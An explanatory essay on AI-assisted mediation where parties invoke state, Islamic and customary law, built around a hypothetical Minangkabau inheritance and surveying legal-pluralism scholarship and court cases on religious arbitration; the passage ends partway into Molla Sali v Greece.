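# AI mediation between parties who appeal to different systems of law and custom

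## Disputes in which the parties recognise different laws

Artificial intelligence, chiefly language models, can be used to advise or mediate between people who disagree about whose rules apply to them. One person may rely on the law of the state, another on the law of a religion, and a third on the custom of a people or clan. Each is a normative system, a body of rules with its own sources and recognised interpreters. These disputes often concern land, marriage, children or inheritance. The subject draws on legal anthropology, theories of mediation, and tests of how language models answer legal and religious questions.

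Inheritance is a convenient example because each system's result is a number. The case below is imaginary, but its rules come from the Indonesian province of West Sumatra, the homeland of the Minangkabau. They are a Muslim people who pass down clan membership and clan land through women.

### An inheritance in West Sumatra

A man dies and leaves a widow, a son, a daughter and his sister's children. He had bought a house worth 240 and held a rice field worth 120 that came to him through his mother's clan. He has no debts, no surviving parents and no will, and his wife had no share of her own in the house. The family agrees on these facts. The son holds that a Muslim's property passes by Islamic law. The widow and the daughter ask for the equal shares of the civil code. The sister's children say that the field was never his to leave.

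| Rules applied | Widow | Son | Daughter | Sister's children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic shares over house and field | 45 | 210 | 105 | 0 |
| Equal civil shares over house and field | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Matrilineal custom for the field, Islamic shares for the house | 30 | 140 | 70 | 120 (the field) |

The Islamic figures follow Indonesia's Compilation of Islamic Law (*Lampiran kompilasi hukum islam*), guidelines that the government issued in the early 1990s for the country's religious courts. Under Article 180 a widow takes one eighth if her husband left children, which is 45 out of 360. The other 315 goes to the children, and under Article 176 a son takes twice as much as a daughter. A sister's children are not among the classes of heir listed in Article 174. The widow's eighth comes from a verse of the Qur'an that *Perbandingan Pembagian Warisan untuk Janda Menurut Kitab Undang-Undang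 Hukum Perdata* (2015), an Indonesian comparison of widows' shares, quotes beside Article 180. The two-to-one ratio between sons and daughters is in the preceding verse. Some of the Compilation's drafters wanted to drop this ratio, but the published text kept it. According to *Inching Toward Equality*, from the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML), the leaders of the project hoped to give male and female relatives equal status.

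The first row simplifies the treatment of the field by stating the son's claim at its broadest. Article 171 defines the estate as what the dead person owned, plus that person's rights, so a jurist who thinks the clan owned the field can leave it out and still apply Islamic law faithfully. Most religious leaders in West Sumatra have in effect done so. The anthropologists Franz and Keebet von Benda-Beckmann report in *Changing One Is Changing All* that the Islamic side decided fairly early to leave inherited clan land to custom and to fight over property that people had acquired themselves.

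The second row is based on the *Indonesian Civil Code*, which is of Dutch colonial origin. Children inherit equal shares whatever their sex or age (Article 852), and a surviving spouse counts as a child (Article 852a), so the three heirs receive 120 each. A lower limit can apply to the spouse of a second marriage, but the case assumes a first marriage. The nature and origin of the assets make no difference to succession (Article 849), so the field and the house are pooled.

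A Muslim family in Indonesia could probably not obtain this result in court. Eddy Mahadi, a Muslim citizen, asked the Constitutional Court for the option of using national civil law, arguing that a 2006 statute on the religious courts had removed it. The judges dismissed his petition in November 2025 because its reasoning was too vague to assess, and did not rule on his question (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *Petition on the Inheritance Law Provisions Unclear*, 2025). The row shows what the widow and daughter want, and perhaps what they think fair, more than what an Indonesian judge would award them.

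The customary row of the table is the most simplified. Khairuddin, Achyar and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Customary Inheritance Disputes within Indonesia's National Legal System*, interviewed customary leaders and judges in West Sumatra about *harta pusaka tinggi*, the ancestral property of a clan. The clan owns such land collectively, and a senior maternal uncle manages it. Authority over it passes from him to his sisters' children, and nobody divides it. The 120 in the table is therefore the value of a field that the sister's children may use but could not split into cash shares. In one village whose leaders the researchers interviewed, whoever works the land keeps two thirds of the proceeds and the clan receives one third, though arrangements differ from clan to clan.

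It is harder to say which law governs the house. At seminars in 1952 and 1968, customary and religious leaders endorsed a compromise in which clan land follows *adat*, the Indonesian word for customary law, which varies by community, and self-acquired property follows Islamic law. Khairuddin and colleagues describe the same division, adding that families may settle the acquired property by agreement instead. But the von Benda-Beckmanns found that the civil courts, which received nearly all such disputes between 1980 and 2004, gave a man's acquired property to his children under what the Supreme Court in 1968 called "changed adat law", without applying strict Islamic shares. Under the older adat, the house too would have gone to his matrilineal kin, and the sister's children would have taken all 360. The table uses the compromise, which leaders on both sides publicly endorse.

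Whether the couple acquired the house together during the marriage matters far more to the widow than the choice between the Islamic and customary rows. If they did, she would first take half of it, 120, as her own under Article 96 of the Compilation. She would then inherit an eighth of the remaining half, 15, and so receive 135 from the house instead of 30. An adviser who went straight to the inheritance shares without asking when the couple acquired the house would then cost her 105.

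### Where the disagreement lies

The son and his cousins disagree only about the field. Both sides accept that the house is divided 30 to the widow, 140 to the son and 70 to the daughter. They dispute whether the field belongs to the estate, with 70 at stake for the son. A mediator who asks them how the field should be inherited has already taken the son's side, because asking this presupposes that the field was the dead man's to pass on. This mistake is easy to make because the two systems separate legal questions differently. As the von Benda-Beckmanns point out, adat has no clear distinction between property law and inheritance law, and changing who inherits a piece of land changes what kind of property it is.

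The overlap on the house is also useful because it covers 240 of the 360, and the son and his cousins can settle that part without deciding whether Islam or custom ranks higher. The widow and daughter, however, ask for civil shares of both assets, which would divide the house into three parts of 80.

Even the agreement on the house may not last beyond the present heirs, who could sign the same division today and still disagree about what it means for their grandchildren. According to Khairuddin and colleagues, acquired property that passes undivided through three generations becomes ancestral clan property, but religious leaders have long pressed for property once inherited under Islamic law to always pass that way.

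Each party in the example does best under the system they invoke, but this does not prove bad faith. People grow up within these systems, and a niece who has worked clan land all her life would have reasons to believe it belongs to the clan even if it were worth little.

### How this differs from ordinary disputes

Most disputes over Minangkabau land are probably simpler than this one. In *Property, Politics, and Conflict* (1994), the von Benda-Beckmanns compared village disputes in Minangkabau and on the island of Ambon. They found that the central issue in Minangkabau was usually evidence of whether a plot was the inherited property of a certain lineage. If the son says his father bought the field from a neighbour, and the cousins say it came from their grandmother, both sides may still accept that clan land stays in the clan. They disagree about a fact, which witnesses or documents could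 settle, although the same study describes disputants who lied and falsified papers. A mediator should ask where the field came from before assuming that two legal systems are in conflict.

People can also accept the same rule but disagree about its meaning. Minangkabau custom forbids the sale of ancestral land but lets a clan pawn it for four purposes: to pay for a funeral, to pay for the wedding of an adult unmarried woman, to repair the clan house, and to install a titled leader. Customary leaders told Khairuddin and colleagues that some clans now also pawn land for school fees. If two cousins disagree about whether custom allows this, they both still recognise custom and would take the question to the same elders.

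If the man had moved to the Netherlands and left a flat there, Indonesian and Dutch law might differ on who inherits and how much. Such a dispute between the laws of two states seems closer to the running case, but neither family lawyer would deny that the other country's law is law, and a court with jurisdiction can end the matter. The rules of private international law select one state's law by a link such as the dead person's last residence or the location of the land, though the courts of two countries may select differently.

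The Minangkabau family has no rule that everyone accepts for choosing which law applies. Indonesia's courts have one, but a party who appeals to custom may not accept that the state has the final say. In 2000 the provincial association of adat councils declared void a 1972 document that had transferred village land to a cement factory, arguing that adat does not allow anyone to part with village commons permanently. The association disputed the state's authority to approve such a transfer, not what the document said.

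### Kinds of law

State law consists of the rules that a state's legislature, government and courts make and enforce. Religious law rests on sources that believers regard as sacred or authoritative and on scholars' interpretations of them. Islamic jurisprudence, or *fiqh*, has several schools, which can reach different valid rulings on the same question. Customary law consists of rules, often unwritten, that a community treats as binding through practice and through its own authorities. Indigenous law is the law of an Indigenous people. It may include treaties and enacted rules as well as custom, so not every Indigenous legal order is an unwritten tradition.

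These kinds differ in the source of a rule's authority, but in practice the sources mix. The Compilation has religious content, yet a government issued it for use in state courts and deliberately avoided calling it a law. Village adat councils in West Sumatra apply custom, but provincial regulations prescribe who sits on them, and the councils charge registration fees and take written applications.

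The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Civil Code Provision on Inheritance Declared Constitutional* (2021) reports a case in which a representative of the Ambon-Lease customary community challenged the inheritance articles of the Civil Code and lost. The judges held that customary law is a subsystem of the national legal system and one of the sources on which Indonesian courts decide cases. This gives custom a secure place in court but makes that place depend on the state, and some defenders of custom reject that dependence.

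### Adviser, mediator and arbitrator

Someone can help with such a dispute in several roles, and it matters who makes the final decision and what binds the parties.

An adviser works for one party. The adviser may tell the daughter what each system would give her and what she risks by insisting on one of them, but she decides what to do, and the advice binds nobody. A mediator works with all the parties and cannot impose a result. If the parties agree to a settlement, it can bind them as a contract, within the limits of the applicable law. An arbitrator decides the dispute for the parties, who consent beforehand to accept the decision, and courts will usually enforce it. A judge also decides the dispute but does not need the parties' consent.

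The adat council of a Minangkabau village starts out much like a mediator but can end up acting much like an arbitrator. It takes up a dispute only after the household and then the clan have failed to settle it. In the procedure that Khairuddin and colleagues describe, a person claiming property deposits a bracelet as a sign of serious intent. The council questions the two sides separately, partly to keep them from fighting, and its members reach their own conclusions by consensus, without a vote. Parties who reach an agreement sign it and must carry it out. If they do not agree, the council can issue a decision, and a dissatisfied party has fifteen days to respond or appeal.

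A legally enforceable decision can also have little practical effect. In the villages that the von Benda-Beckmanns studied, people took land cases as far as the Supreme Court, but its judgments often changed little. The winner gained leverage for the next round of negotiation. A settlement that the cousins, the widow and the clan elders all regard as legitimate may hold better than an enforceable award that half of them reject.

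Article 183 of the Compilation involves both advice and mediation, because it lets heirs agree to divide an estate in some other way once each of them knows his or her share. The son and daughter could split the house equally, but only after somebody had told the daughter that her share was 70 and her brother that his was 140. Whoever supplies those figures affects what the heirs consent to.

### How a language model enters the dispute

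A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further with examples and ratings so that it answers questions and follows instructions. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude lets people use a language model through a chat window, often with tools for searching the web or reading documents. Its reply to a question about inheritance depends on the writing used in training, the developer's instructions, anything it retrieves, and what the user types. One party to the family's dispute may consult the assistant alone, or all the parties may use it as a neutral third party.

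If the son asks for advice on his own, he might say that he is a Muslim whose father left a house and a rice field, and ask how to divide them. If he does not mention the clan, the reply may well be 45, 210 and 105. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody is present to object that the field was never his father's, so he goes to the family meeting believing that 210 is his by right. His cousin, describing the same field as clan land, may receive an answer that leaves the son nothing from it. Both answers follow correctly from the descriptions given, but each description assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the father owned the field. A good adviser would ask where the field came from and tell the son that his cousins have a claim under custom, and could still help him argue his own case.

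In two-party mediation, both sides of the family consult one assistant together and can correct each other's accounts. This gives the model more of the facts, but a reply that simply applies one system does more damage. If the reply opens with Islamic shares over all 360, with no mention that this is a choice of framework, it has decided the question that divided the family. An adviser to the son may properly begin from the law he lives by, provided that he also hears about the others, but a mediator who begins there has ruled against the cousins before hearing from them.

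## Legal pluralism and what counts as law

The sister's children in the West Sumatran family rely on rules that no legislature passed. Lawyers and anthropologists have argued for about fifty years over whether such rules are law. They use the term "legal pluralism" for a setting with more than one legal order. A mediator takes some position in this argument just by choosing words, because "the law" and "your customs" do not sound equally binding to people dividing a field.

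### Griffiths against legal centralism

Much of the debate goes back to *What Is Legal Pluralism?*, a 1986 essay by the legal scholar John Griffiths. Griffiths attacked a view he called legal centralism. In the summary that Gordon Woodman, another legal scholar, quotes from the essay, centralists hold that the state's law is and ought to be the only law, that it should be the same for everybody, and that a single set of state institutions should run it. This view mixes a description with a recommendation, and Griffiths thought that lawyers who accepted the recommendation had come to believe that the world already looked that way.

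Griffiths held that legal pluralism exists in a social group when people's behaviour follows more than one legal order. Shahar (2008), in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, stresses that for Griffiths two sets of rules on paper were not enough. The Minangkabau clearly meet this definition, since they inherit clan land by adat and other property largely by different rules. It is doubtful that the equal shares in the state's Civil Code add another legal order, because if hardly any Muslim family divides property by them, they play little part in the behaviour Griffiths wanted to study.

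Griffiths distinguished weak from strong legal pluralism. Pluralism is weak when the state applies different bodies of law to different groups, as the Ottoman Empire did when it gave each recognised religious community its own courts. It is strong when state law operates beside legal orders that do not depend on it. Griffiths regarded only strong pluralism as a fact about society. He saw weak pluralism as a way of arranging state law, and thought that scholars who studied only that had already accepted the state's claim to decide what law is.

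Drawing on Jacques Vanderlinden's earlier work, Woodman also identifies a practical difference. When a state controls the plurality, one can nearly always reconcile its bodies of law, if only through a higher rule about which prevails. Independent legal orders may contradict each other with no such rule above them, as in the dispute over the field.

Weak pluralism still raises hard questions, such as which group a person belongs to, whether a person can change the law that applies to them, and which law governs a dealing between members of two groups (Merry, 1988, *Legal Pluralism*). Educated Africans in the colonial period, for instance, resented it when courts judged them by African rather than European law.

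### Moore's semi-autonomous social field

Griffiths identified where a legal order exists by using the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore's concept of the semi-autonomous social field, from *Law and Social Change* (1973). Such a field is a social setting that can make its own rules and pressure or persuade people to keep them, but remains open to rules and forces from outside. It can be a single organised group or a trade in which many separate firms deal with one another.

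Moore's example was the making of expensive dresses in New York. A firm known as a jobber had the dresses designed and supplied the cloth, and a contractor's workshop cut and sewed them. A contract with the garment workers' union set wages and hours. Each design sold for only a short time, so when orders came in, the workshop ran well beyond the permitted hours. Moore writes that nobody could have made a profit without regularly breaking the contract. The union's agent, whose job was to enforce it, ignored the violations, and the workers kept quiet in return for favours at other times. The contractor gave the agent whiskey at Christmas and made dresses for the agent's wife that retailed for about $300 each.

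No court would have enforced these favours, but a contractor who stopped giving them would have gone out of business. People followed the unofficial rules because they wanted to stay in the trade, and the same motive determined how far they observed the official contract. Moore concluded that a new statute always applies to people who already have obligations to each other, and that these obligations are often stronger than the statute.

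The dress trade is an illustration more than a finding, since Moore did no fieldwork there and relied on books and conversations with people in the business. She did her fieldwork among the Chagga of Mount Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. In *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa*, Moore (2015) describes what happened there in 1993 after a prosperous man named Elifasi died, leaving a wife, several former wives and many children. Within days his kin, neighbours and creditors met to confirm who would receive his property. An heir presumably has to go on living beside these people and borrowing from them, so their decision has a weight that a distant court's may lack.

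A Minangkabau clan fits Moore's description well. It has its own rules about who works a field, and a member who defies them may lose the support of relatives as well as the land. This would help explain why Supreme Court judgments about village land have often changed so little.

### Merry's review and the power of the state

In a 1988 review of the research, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry separated "classic" legal pluralism, the study of indigenous and European law in colonised societies, from "new" legal pluralism, in which researchers looked for several normative orders in countries such as the United States and Britain. On the newer view, nearly every society is plural, because factories, universities and families all make rules and deal with people who break them.

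Merry's review is most useful on how these orders affect one another. Early researchers saw them as parallel and separate. In the 1960s and early 1970s, several scholars treated state law as a powerful tool for remaking society, and the results often disappointed them. Turkey replaced Ottoman Islamic law with the Swiss civil code in 1926, yet researchers writing in the 1970s found that most people still followed customs incompatible with the code. Change came slowly. For example, women began to take family problems to court more often.

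By the 1980s scholars were describing how state law and informal justice influenced each other. Papua New Guinea created village courts in 1973 as informal alternatives to the state's courts, but the ones the anthropologist George Westermark studied had tables, a national flag and magistrates with badges, who were asking for uniforms and handcuffs. In the other direction, the Philippine government set up "neighbourhood justice" and put state officials in charge of it.

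Merry also insisted that state law differs from the other orders, because it has the state's coercive power and a symbolic authority that they lack. Even people who stay out of court consider what a court might do when they bargain. A mediator can therefore accept adat as law without treating a clan elder's ruling and a court's judgment as interchangeable, and the daughter needs to know which of them state officials can enforce.

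### Does the word stretch too far?

Merry found that once scholars rejected legal centralism, calling every other form of ordering "law" confused the analysis, and she saw no agreed line between law and the rest of social life. The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha developed this worry into a sharper criticism in a 1993 essay. As Shahar summarises the essay, Tamanaha argued that few lawyers still held the centralist view that Griffiths was attacking. His more serious objection was that if rules people enforce on each other without the state are law, then so are habits, etiquette and even table manners, and the word no longer distinguishes law from other social rules. On Shahar's reading, Tamanaha wanted to reserve "law" for the rules that state institutions enforce.

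Roberts (1998), in *Against Legal Pluralism*, welcomed the attention to other kinds of order but asked why lawyers had to label them law. The Western idea of law developed with secular government in Europe and later with colonial administration, and it refers to a specialised activity with a sharp boundary around it. Lawyers who find "law" in a village that draws no such boundary impose their own vocabulary on what the villagers do. Roberts recalled the anthropologist Paul Bohannan's warning against using a category from one's own society to analyse every other. He also noted that Moore had been careful to write about normative fields in general, not only about law. His objection also applies to a mediator who calls adat "law" out of respect, because the label may encourage everyone to read adat as a rulebook.

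The most developed reply is that people with different jobs need different concepts. Franz von Benda-Beckmann (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?*, observed that a judge has to arrive at one law to decide a case, and so cannot apply legal pluralism. An anthropologist comparing societies needs a concept wide enough to include British and Minangkabau rules and to show how they differ. He proposed, roughly, that law consists of ideas about how things are and ought to be that people assert as valid for a certain group or territory. Researchers can then investigate in each case whether those ideas come from a state, are written down, or are interpreted by specialists. The concept does not imply that every society has law or that the law is just. He added that anyone who thinks the concept of law is unfit for comparing societies must also give up using "state law" to compare them.

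This definition only partly separates law from table manners. On his account, legal rules can determine whether a transaction is valid, and bad manners at a wedding do not void the marriage. But people also assert rules of etiquette as valid for a group, and he conceded that the concept might need refining.

Woodman was less troubled by vague definitions. He suggested that the vagueness of the early ones may have been a merit, because it let later scholars refine the concept for their own purposes, and that arguing about distinctions often suggests something new to investigate. He noted that by the 1980s anthropologists were doing their research without much concern for whether what they studied should be called law. That approach is reasonable for a researcher but less helpful to a mediator, because the parties may want to know the same day whether the clan's rules count.

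In *Scientific Versus Folk Legal Pluralism*, Tamanaha (2021) gave an answer that a mediator can use. Tamanaha regretted the tone of the 1993 essay and explained that it had criticized the social-scientific definition, not non-state law itself. As a government lawyer on Yap, in Micronesia, Tamanaha had seen custom handle many legal matters, often more effectively than the state system.

Tamanaha (2023), in *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences*, holds that law is whatever people collectively recognise as law. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, state law ultimately rests on a shared convention of treating it as law. But Hart called customary law "pre-legal" because it lacked developed rules for recognising, changing and applying its other rules. Tamanaha replies that Hart had taken the features of state law as the standard for all law. If recognition makes state law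 count as law, it should do the same for religious and customary law. This definition excludes table manners, since hardly anyone regards them as law.

It is less clear whose recognition counts. Tamanaha accepts that colonial law was law even when only the colonisers recognised it, so one group's recognition seems to be enough. In the Minangkabau family, the clan's rules would then be law even if the son rejects them, and so would Islamic inheritance law. The test does not rank the two. It also depends on translation. Hamid-Walker (2025) writes in *Inventing Adat* that *dharma* in precolonial Bali covered law, duty, morality and customary observance together. Either yes or no would therefore have been a fair answer to whether *dharma* was law.

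Recognition still seems the most practical test for a mediator, who can ask the parties which rules they regard as binding and whom they trust to interpret them.

### A state with more than one law

Shahar noticed that both sides had argued at length about the meaning of "law" but taken "the state" for granted. Griffiths and, in his early work, Tamanaha pictured the state as one consistent body, clearly separate from society. Shahar proposed seeing it as a collection of institutions whose boundary with society is blurred and shifting. On this view, choosing between two courts of the same state may matter as much as choosing between a court and a clan, so weak pluralism deserves more attention than Griffiths gave it. Woodman, too, had counted differences within state law as a form of pluralism. Tamanaha notes, for example, that many US states have legalised marijuana while federal law makes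 possession a crime, so the same act can be legal under state law and illegal under federal law.

Indonesia's court system supports Shahar's point. Its religious courts are state courts, under the same Supreme Court as the civil courts, and they hear inheritance cases between Muslims. Law 7 of 1989 gave them this jurisdiction but let the parties choose beforehand which inheritance law to use. The 2006 statute at issue in Eddy Mahadi's petition removed that choice and allowed the religious courts to decide an ownership dispute that arises within such a case, if the parties are Muslims. Non-Muslims take inheritance disputes to the civil courts.

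For a Muslim family, then, state law applies Islamic law, so the son can say that both his religion and his government support him. The cousins' best argument in court is probably that the field never belonged to the dead man. Civil courts in West Sumatra have long heard such claims. A mediator who lists the family's positions as "state", "religion" and "custom" would make the widow's legal position look stronger than it is and the son's look weaker.

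The village adat council is just as hard to classify. Its authority comes from the titled heads of the lineages, but in 1983 a provincial regulation recognised it as the representative of an "adat law community". The von Benda-Beckmanns also report that officials came under pressure to join President Suharto's ruling party. In Griffiths's scheme, the council is an example of strong pluralism when the lineage heads act on their own authority and of weak pluralism when they carry out the province's regulation, though they may do both in one meeting.

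### Parties shop for forums, and forums for disputes

People who can take a dispute to several authorities tend to choose the one that seems most likely to favour them. Keebet von Benda-Beckmann described this practice, called forum shopping, in a 1981 article about Bukit Hijau, a Minangkabau village. She and her husband Franz had collected the material in 1974 and 1975. Villagers could turn to courts, police and civil servants, or to lineages, neighbourhood groups and several levels of village leadership, and the powers of these bodies overlapped.

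Her main case was a quarrel over a fishpond. As Lund (2021) retells it in *Forum shopping and shopping forums*, the parties largely agreed about who owned the pond and who had done what, and they hardly disputed the rules. They disagreed about which institution could decide what those actions meant, including whether the community had asked the owner in the proper way to give up the pond. A mediator who focused on establishing the facts and explaining the rules would have missed what the quarrel was about.

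Keebet von Benda-Beckmann also found that forums shop for disputes, which they use for their own, mostly local political, ends. Lund explains that when a council confirms someone's right to land, the owner gains a recognised right and the council is also recognised as a body that can grant one. An office with little authority can gain more because people keep bringing their disputes to it. Some institutions in the village acted as a neutral umpire at one point and as an interested party at another.

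Not everyone can choose which forum hears their dispute. Merry reports from the same article that the state courts refused to hear women's claims to rice plots because only the official representative of a lineage could sue, so a woman could not use those courts to free her land from the lineage head's control. If the same rule applied to the cousins' field, a niece who had worked it for years would depend on her uncle to defend her claim.

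Mediation gives the parties another forum besides the elders or a judge, and the party who proposes it may expect to do better there. A mediator gains standing from each family that accepts the offer to mediate, and a company that offers mediation by software presumably does too.

### Adat, Islam and the state

Minangkabau people speak of adat, Islam and the state as three interwoven threads of legitimate authority. The von Benda-Beckmanns trace how the three came to depend on one another. Islam reached West Sumatra in the sixteenth century and at first left most secular matters to adat, but adat borrowed Islamic vocabulary. In Islamic law the *warith* are the heirs whom the Qur'an names, but in adat the word became *waris* and meant the heirs in the mother's line. The son and his cousins could all sign a statement that the field goes to the *waris* while meaning different people by the word.

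Open conflict came in the early nineteenth century, when the Padri, a strict Islamic movement, condemned inherited lineage property as a heathen practice. Some adat leaders asked for help from the Dutch, who until then had only a trading post on the coast. The Dutch defeated the Padri and made the region part of their empire. They governed through adat leaders and backed them against Islam, which they saw as a political threat. Their support for adat was limited, however, and in 1874 the colonial government claimed control of all "waste" land, which in practice meant the village commons.

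The balance has shifted several times since then. In 1983 the Indonesian government split the traditional village, the *nagari*, into smaller units in which adat leaders had no place. In 1999 the von Benda-Beckmanns returned to a village where they had worked in the 1970s and found the roof of its adat hall leaking. After Suharto fell in 1998, the province restored the nagari, and adat leaders gained influence. This change in adat's relationship with the state upset its balance with Islam, and Islamic leaders responded with a campaign to go "back to the *surau*", the village prayer house.

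The motto meant to settle how adat relates to Islamic law has changed. People now say that adat rests on the sharia and the sharia on the Qur'an, but an older version treated adat and religious law as equals, each resting on the other. If the son quotes the current motto to show that Islam comes first, his cousins can answer with the older one. The two systems have borrowed terms and institutions from each other for centuries, but the von Benda-Beckmanns found general agreement that they remain distinct, so a mediator should not expect the family to accept that they are the same.

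### How colonial rule fixed custom in writing

Turning custom into rules that a state court can apply changes it. In Tamanaha's account of customary tribunals, the elders know many norms and exceptions, and they consider how the families have treated each other and how they will live together afterwards. They want an outcome that restores peace. A state judge needs a rule that applies to the facts and produces a winner, so someone has to extract one from the elders' practice. Once that rule is written in a judgment or a handbook, later judges can follow the text while the village's practice continues to change. Scholars therefore distinguish "judicial" customary law from the "living" customary law of the community.

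The choice of what to write down also had political effects. Merry recounts research by Francis Snyder on rice farmers in Senegal, where local people who knew European languages explained indigenous law to French officials. The officials accepted the versions that best matched their own ideas about owning land. Courts in British colonies would not apply customs they considered "repugnant to natural justice". When the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil returned to the Kapauku of New Guinea, he was surprised to find Dutch administrators using his book to decide what Kapauku customary law was.

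Adat went through a similar process. According to Hamid-Walker, Bali had two connected bodies of law before the Dutch conquest. Kings and councils of high priests applied codes of Hindu and Buddhist origin, while villages had their own rules about farming, land and local disputes. The Dutch portrayed royal justice as despotic, removed it by military force, and elevated the village rules. Their published compilations, the *Adatrechtbundels*, put varied local practices into a standard form that officials could administer. The label "adat law" came to cover both Balinese Hindu practice and the Islamic-influenced customs of Sumatra. In West Sumatra the Dutch altered adat government more than they replaced it. They added a village head, an office unknown to precolonial adat, and set up councils that left out some lineage heads, while the full adat councils continued to meet.

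Scholars differ over how much of customary law is a colonial product. Hamid-Walker calls today's adat law a colonial artefact, and the case is strongest for Bali, where conquest destroyed the royal courts. Tamanaha argues that official recognition did not create custom, because people had lived by it for generations and village tribunals, which were outside the colonial legal system, kept handling most disputes. West Sumatra seems to fit Tamanaha's account better, since matrilineal inheritance of land existed there before Dutch rule and has outlasted it. But even when a practice is old, the written version can reflect what colonial officials chose to record. An adviser who finds a rule about clan land in a compilation or an old judgment should therefore ask the clan's elders whether they recognise it.

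### "Law" and "culture" in a mediator's mouth

Tamanaha describes an extreme example of the consequences of deciding what counts as law. In an 1877 judgment in New Zealand, Chief Justice Prendergast declared that the Māori had no law, and treated two statutes that had recognised their customary property rights as void. Māori communities went on living by their own law for some time, but the state's courts no longer had to take account of it. Von Benda-Beckmann (2001) writes in *Legal Pluralism and Social Justice in Economic and Political Development* that deciding whether a claim has the sanction of law is "a highly political matter", because law determines rights over people and over resources such as land and water.

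A mediator has far less power than a chief justice, but a mediator's wording can have a similar effect. Suppose the mediator tells the family that the law gives the son 70 from the field, although Minangkabau culture would keep it in the clan. The family hears that the son has a right while his cousins have a preference. People expect to compromise over preferences, so the cousins, rather than the son, now have to justify themselves. A mediator who admired local tradition could make the opposite mistake by speaking of "the law of the clan" and "the son's religious beliefs".

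A mediator can call both sets of rules law without approving of them. The mediator can recognise adat as law and still tell a niece that it leaves her dependent on her uncle, or explain the Islamic shares and point out that the daughter receives half as much as her brother. A mediator who respects both systems equally can still discuss power, because the family needs to know which court might hear the case and what it could enforce.

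It is probably safest for an AI mediator to call each system by the name its followers use and to say who applies it. The mediator could tell the family that the Compilation, which the religious courts use, gives the son 70 if the field belonged to his father, and that under adat the field belongs to the clan, so his father had no right to leave it to anyone.

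## What states let religious and customary bodies decide, and when consent counts

If the village council decides that the field belongs to the clan and the son then goes to a state court, the court may give the council's decision great weight or none, depending on what the state lets such bodies decide.

States usually give effect to religious or customary rules in one of three ways. Courts enforce a settlement the parties signed or the award of an arbitrator they chose. Some states apply personal law, under which the rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance depend on a person's religion or community, as they do for Muslims in Indonesia. Others recognise customary or Indigenous law itself, in a constitution or through judges' decisions.

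These routes rely on consent to very different degrees. An arbitrator has no power over someone who never agreed to arbitrate, but a personal law can apply to people merely because they were born into a group. Every route is also subject to some mandatory state law, which the parties cannot set aside by agreement.

### Enforcing an arbitrator's award

If the loser of an arbitration does not pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. In many countries the parties may tell the arbitrator to apply religious rules.

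Two merchants in Austria agreed that arbitrators would settle any dispute between them under Islamic law. The arbitrators ordered one merchant to pay the other more than a million euros in damages, according to Lehmann and Petschning's *Islamic Law in Domestic Arbitration* (2026). The loser challenged enforcement, and in May 2025 the Vienna Regional Court for Civil Matters ruled for the winner. Religion Clause's *Austrian Court Approves Arbitration Award Rendered by Panel Applying Islamic Law* (2025) reports that the judges held they only had to make sure the outcome did not violate the fundamental principles of Austrian law, a limit lawyers call public policy, or *ordre public*. They did not examine which Islamic rules the arbitrators had used.

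The ruling caused a political row. In VOL.AT's *After Sharia Ruling in Vienna*, the secretary general of the ÖVP, a governing party, promises that the government will permanently stop the application of sharia rules in Austria. The justice ministry, led by another party, pointed to the public-policy limit and warned against quick fixes. In *Green Light for the Application of Religious Rules in Arbitration*, Eichmüller (2025) thought that the decision should not have surprised anyone who knew Austrian arbitration law.

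A court that looks only at the outcome does not have to interpret Islamic law, which its judges have probably never studied. But it learns little about how the parties reached that outcome. If the son and daughter brought such a court an award that gave him 140 and her 70 from the house, the judges could not tell from the figures whether she had accepted the smaller share out of conviction or because her brother had frightened her.

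### What the state keeps back

Courts interfere much more when a dispute concerns children, violence or marital status. Children cannot consent to their parents' bargain, so a court keeps the power to protect them from it. A family council may reconcile a couple after an assault, but prosecutors can still charge the attacker. Marital status also affects outsiders, such as a future spouse or a pension fund, so many states decide for themselves who is married. The English scheme for arbitrating family finances, launched in 2012, excludes the care of children and people's status.

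Baker (2013), the judge in *AI v MT*, explained how the English High Court dealt with an Orthodox Jewish couple who wanted a rabbi to decide their whole dispute. The mother had stayed in London with their two small daughters, and the father had applied for the girls' return to Toronto, where he said the family had agreed to live. In February 2010 the parents asked Baker to approve an order that would end that application and commit them to binding arbitration by a senior rabbi of a New York beth din, a rabbinical court.

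Baker told them that the order was unlawful, because a couple cannot agree to remove the court's power over issues arising from their marriage or over their children's welfare. He asked what principles the rabbis would apply, and they replied that they followed Jewish law and treated the best interests of the children as the primary consideration, which is close to the English rule. Baker then allowed the arbitration on the condition that its result would not bind the court. Each parent could reject the result if it was plainly unfair or contrary to the children's welfare. He also made the girls wards of court, which kept them under the court's protection.

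The beth din soon ruled that the elder girl should spend five nights with her father in Canada after Passover. The mother felt a religious duty to accept the ruling but was anxious about her daughter. Baker heard both parents by telephone and approved the visit. He gave weight to the rabbis' decision, but said he would have refused without hesitation if he had thought the visit bad for the child.

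The award arrived in September 2011, after about eighteen months instead of the expected few weeks. Under Jewish law the father also had to give the mother a *get*, a religious divorce. An Orthodox woman who separates without one suffers great stigma and is called an *agunah*, or chained woman. The mother would not agree to the award without the get, and the father would not give the get until the court had approved the award. One morning in April 2012, Baker said he was prepared to make the order. The couple then went to the London Beth Din for the get, and he made the order that evening. They still needed a civil divorce.

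This success may not carry over to other cases. Baker warned that a court might not accept another religious authority in the same way. The couple also had wealthy, supportive families and some of the best family barristers in England. Even so, the court never saw their financial disclosure, and they acknowledged that the financial terms might go against their English solicitors' advice. Baker found those terms unobjectionable. The usual reason for letting parties settle financial matters themselves is that adults can look after their own interests, but critics of religious arbitration doubt that this is always true within a family.

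### Personal law against a person's wishes

Greece long applied Islamic family and inheritance law to the Muslim minority of Western Thrace, citing treaties from the early twentieth century. *Molla Sali v Greece*, a 2018 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a widow from that minority. Her husband had left her everything in a notarised will made under the Greek Civil Code. His two sisters challenged the will, arguing that Islamic law governed a Muslim's estate. Two Greek courts upheld it, but in 2013 the Court of Cassation held that it had no effect, and the widow lost three quarters of what her husband had left her.

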